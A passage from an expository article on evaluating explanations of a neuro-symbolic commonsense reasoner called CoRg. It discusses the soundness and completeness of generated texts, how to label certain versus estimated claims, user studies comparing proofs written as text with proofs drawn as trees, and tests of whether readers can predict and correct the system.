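Suppose a text about the frozen pond yields all four facts of the trace, plus one that isn't in the trace, that ice covers the pond. Its completeness is 100%, but its soundness is 80%, because four of its five facts are in the trace. A text that mentions only the freezing might yield two of the four facts, for a soundness of 100% and a completeness of 50%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat these two shortfalls very differently, because anything unsound could mislead the reader, whereas leaving facts out is often good editing.

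The test used 420 certificates, which are formal records showing that a financial process obeys or breaks a rule. The small network scored 90.0% for soundness, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 combinations of large language models. With a single fixed setting, it scored only 61.7%. The improvement came from choosing among several settings, and the comparison program helped make that choice, so the 90.0% partly reflects a search for texts that pass this test.

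Rodriguez and colleagues regard 90.0% as a lower bound, because the second network sometimes fails to rebuild a record from a faithful text. But the test can also pass an unfaithful text. A record holds only certain kinds of fact, so a clause such as "which is why people skate there" might not change the rebuilt version. Someone still has to read the text for words like "because" and "therefore", which often introduce claims that no trace contains.

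### Label what is certain and what is estimated

Some statements in an explanation of a hybrid reasoner are much more reliable than others. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes marking which parts the logical structure guarantees and which are only best-effort accounts of what a neural network did. The proposal is meant for industries such as drug manufacturing, where an auditor may ask why a step happened at that point, what evidence the language model used, and whether the result met the formal rules. A process record can show exactly why the step happened when it did, but the language model's own account of its evidence may not match what happened inside it. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has built the system yet.

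Two labels are not quite enough for CoRg. The statement "without 'pond', boats would have won" is about the network, but it isn't an estimate, because anyone can rerun the scorer and get the same result. Calling "pond" the main reason is an interpretation of several such runs. Four labels would cover the frozen pond:

| Part of the explanation | Label | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The text reports a freezing | translated | KnEWS |
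| Freezing involves cooling | follows from the system's rules | Hyper's trace |
| Without "pond", boats would have won | measured | a rerun of the scorer |
| "Pond" was the main reason | estimated | a comparison of several reruns |

"Follows from the system's rules" is a better label than "guaranteed". CoRg's rules imply that every pond is a pool, but few readers would take "guaranteed" to mean only that a statement follows from the rules.

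When a neural network supplies a fact, the label can include a confidence score. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes a system that recognises hand actions in video. Its facts, such as whether a hand touches an object, have confidence scores, and simple templates can turn its traces into text. A template could print "the hand touches the cup (confidence 0.9)", so the reader would know which fact to check in the video.

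### What studies with readers have found

Alrabbaa and colleagues ran four studies of how people cope with logical proofs. They compared proofs written as text with proofs drawn as trees, in which each conclusion is connected to the statements it follows from.

| Study | People | Comparison | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16 students who knew some logic | text or tree, short or long | talk through four medical proofs and rate them | short proofs rated easier |
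| II | 101 online | none | reasoning test, then logic tasks | test score explained 30% of the variation in the tasks |
| III | 173 online | text or tree, static or interactive | 12 questions about four proofs | trees ranked higher, no difference in performance |
| IV | 108 online | text or tree | 6 questions about two proofs | no effect found |

Brevity had the clearest effect on how easy the explanations seemed. When the students in Study I ranked the four versions from 1 (easiest) to 4, the median rank was 1.5 for short trees, 2 for short texts, 2 for long trees and 3.5 for long texts. The team had expected people with less experience of logic to prefer long texts and experienced people to prefer trees, but found no sign of either preference.

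The finding that text and trees work equally well is much weaker than it looks. In Study III, people answered only 2.36 of the 12 questions correctly on average. Each question had six options and "none of these", so if each had one right answer, guessing would have scored about 1.7. A test this hard can't show much about which format is better. Study IV was easier, with an average of 2.30 out of 6, but scores on its reasoning test didn't predict how well people did, so the team made no further comparisons.

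The online studies also used made-up content, such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", to stop people from relying on what they already knew. This is a sensible way to test whether people follow a proof, but readers of commonsense explanations inevitably bring their own knowledge of ponds and ice. In Study I, which used real medical terms, some people spotted the faulty axiom immediately, without looking at the proof. That spoiled the measurement, but developers want readers to catch such errors, which is a good reason to print CoRg's axioms in plain words.

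*STL* (2023) compared formulas, text and trees for people checking a system's specification. It also found no significant difference in performance, but its participants tended to prefer text, and several stressed that text showed what the symbols meant. Some found trees the hardest format, while others found them the easiest. Since the preferences in the two sets of studies conflict and neither set found an effect on performance, the choice of format probably matters less than keeping the explanation short and spelling out the symbols.

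A more recent study asked students whether a system had understood what they meant, which they knew better than anyone else. The system, *LeanSide* (2026), translates students' written proofs into formal ones, then shows its interpretation in ordinary language. In 27 two-hour sessions, students wrote proofs and revised them using this feedback. Each time, the researchers asked whether the system's version matched what the student had meant, whether the feedback was accurate, and whether any error messages were clear and useful. No student got every problem right before seeing feedback.

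The same question would work for translations in CoRg. If the person who wrote "I then realized that I was not good at math" saw the formula in plain words, they would see at once that KnEWS had represented the narrator as two people.

### Test whether readers can predict the system

Readers' own ratings are unreliable. Alrabbaa and colleagues excluded one person from Study I who rated the proofs as easy without understanding them. A questionnaire about clarity would not have revealed this, and they noticed only because a logic expert watched the recordings of all the interviews.

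Testing comprehension is better, but it doesn't solve the problem either. People could correctly answer any question about "The pond froze, so people could skate on the ice" and still come away with a false idea of CoRg. The tasks in all four studies measured how well people understood a proof, not whether it helped them understand a system.

In such a test, readers could predict CoRg's answers to questions it hasn't seen before. One group would first study faithful explanations of other decisions, another would study pleasant ones a language model invented, and a third would get no explanations. Nobody would see CoRg's answer before predicting it.

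CoRg's poor accuracy is useful for this test. Someone who believes that the system reasons sensibly will predict the right answer every time and match CoRg on only about 52.5% of the questions. The pleasant explanations encourage this strategy. If faithful explanations contain anything useful about the scorer, the readers who studied them should do better than 52.5%. With a highly accurate system, all three groups could score well just by knowing the right answers, so the test would have to concentrate on questions the system gets wrong.

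One can test whether an explanation helps people correct the system by asking them which word or axiom to remove to change the answer, then removing it and rerunning CoRg. In the invented example, readers of the faithful version would choose "pond" and see the answer change to boats. Readers of the pleasant version would probably choose "winter" or "freezing", and the answer would still be skating.
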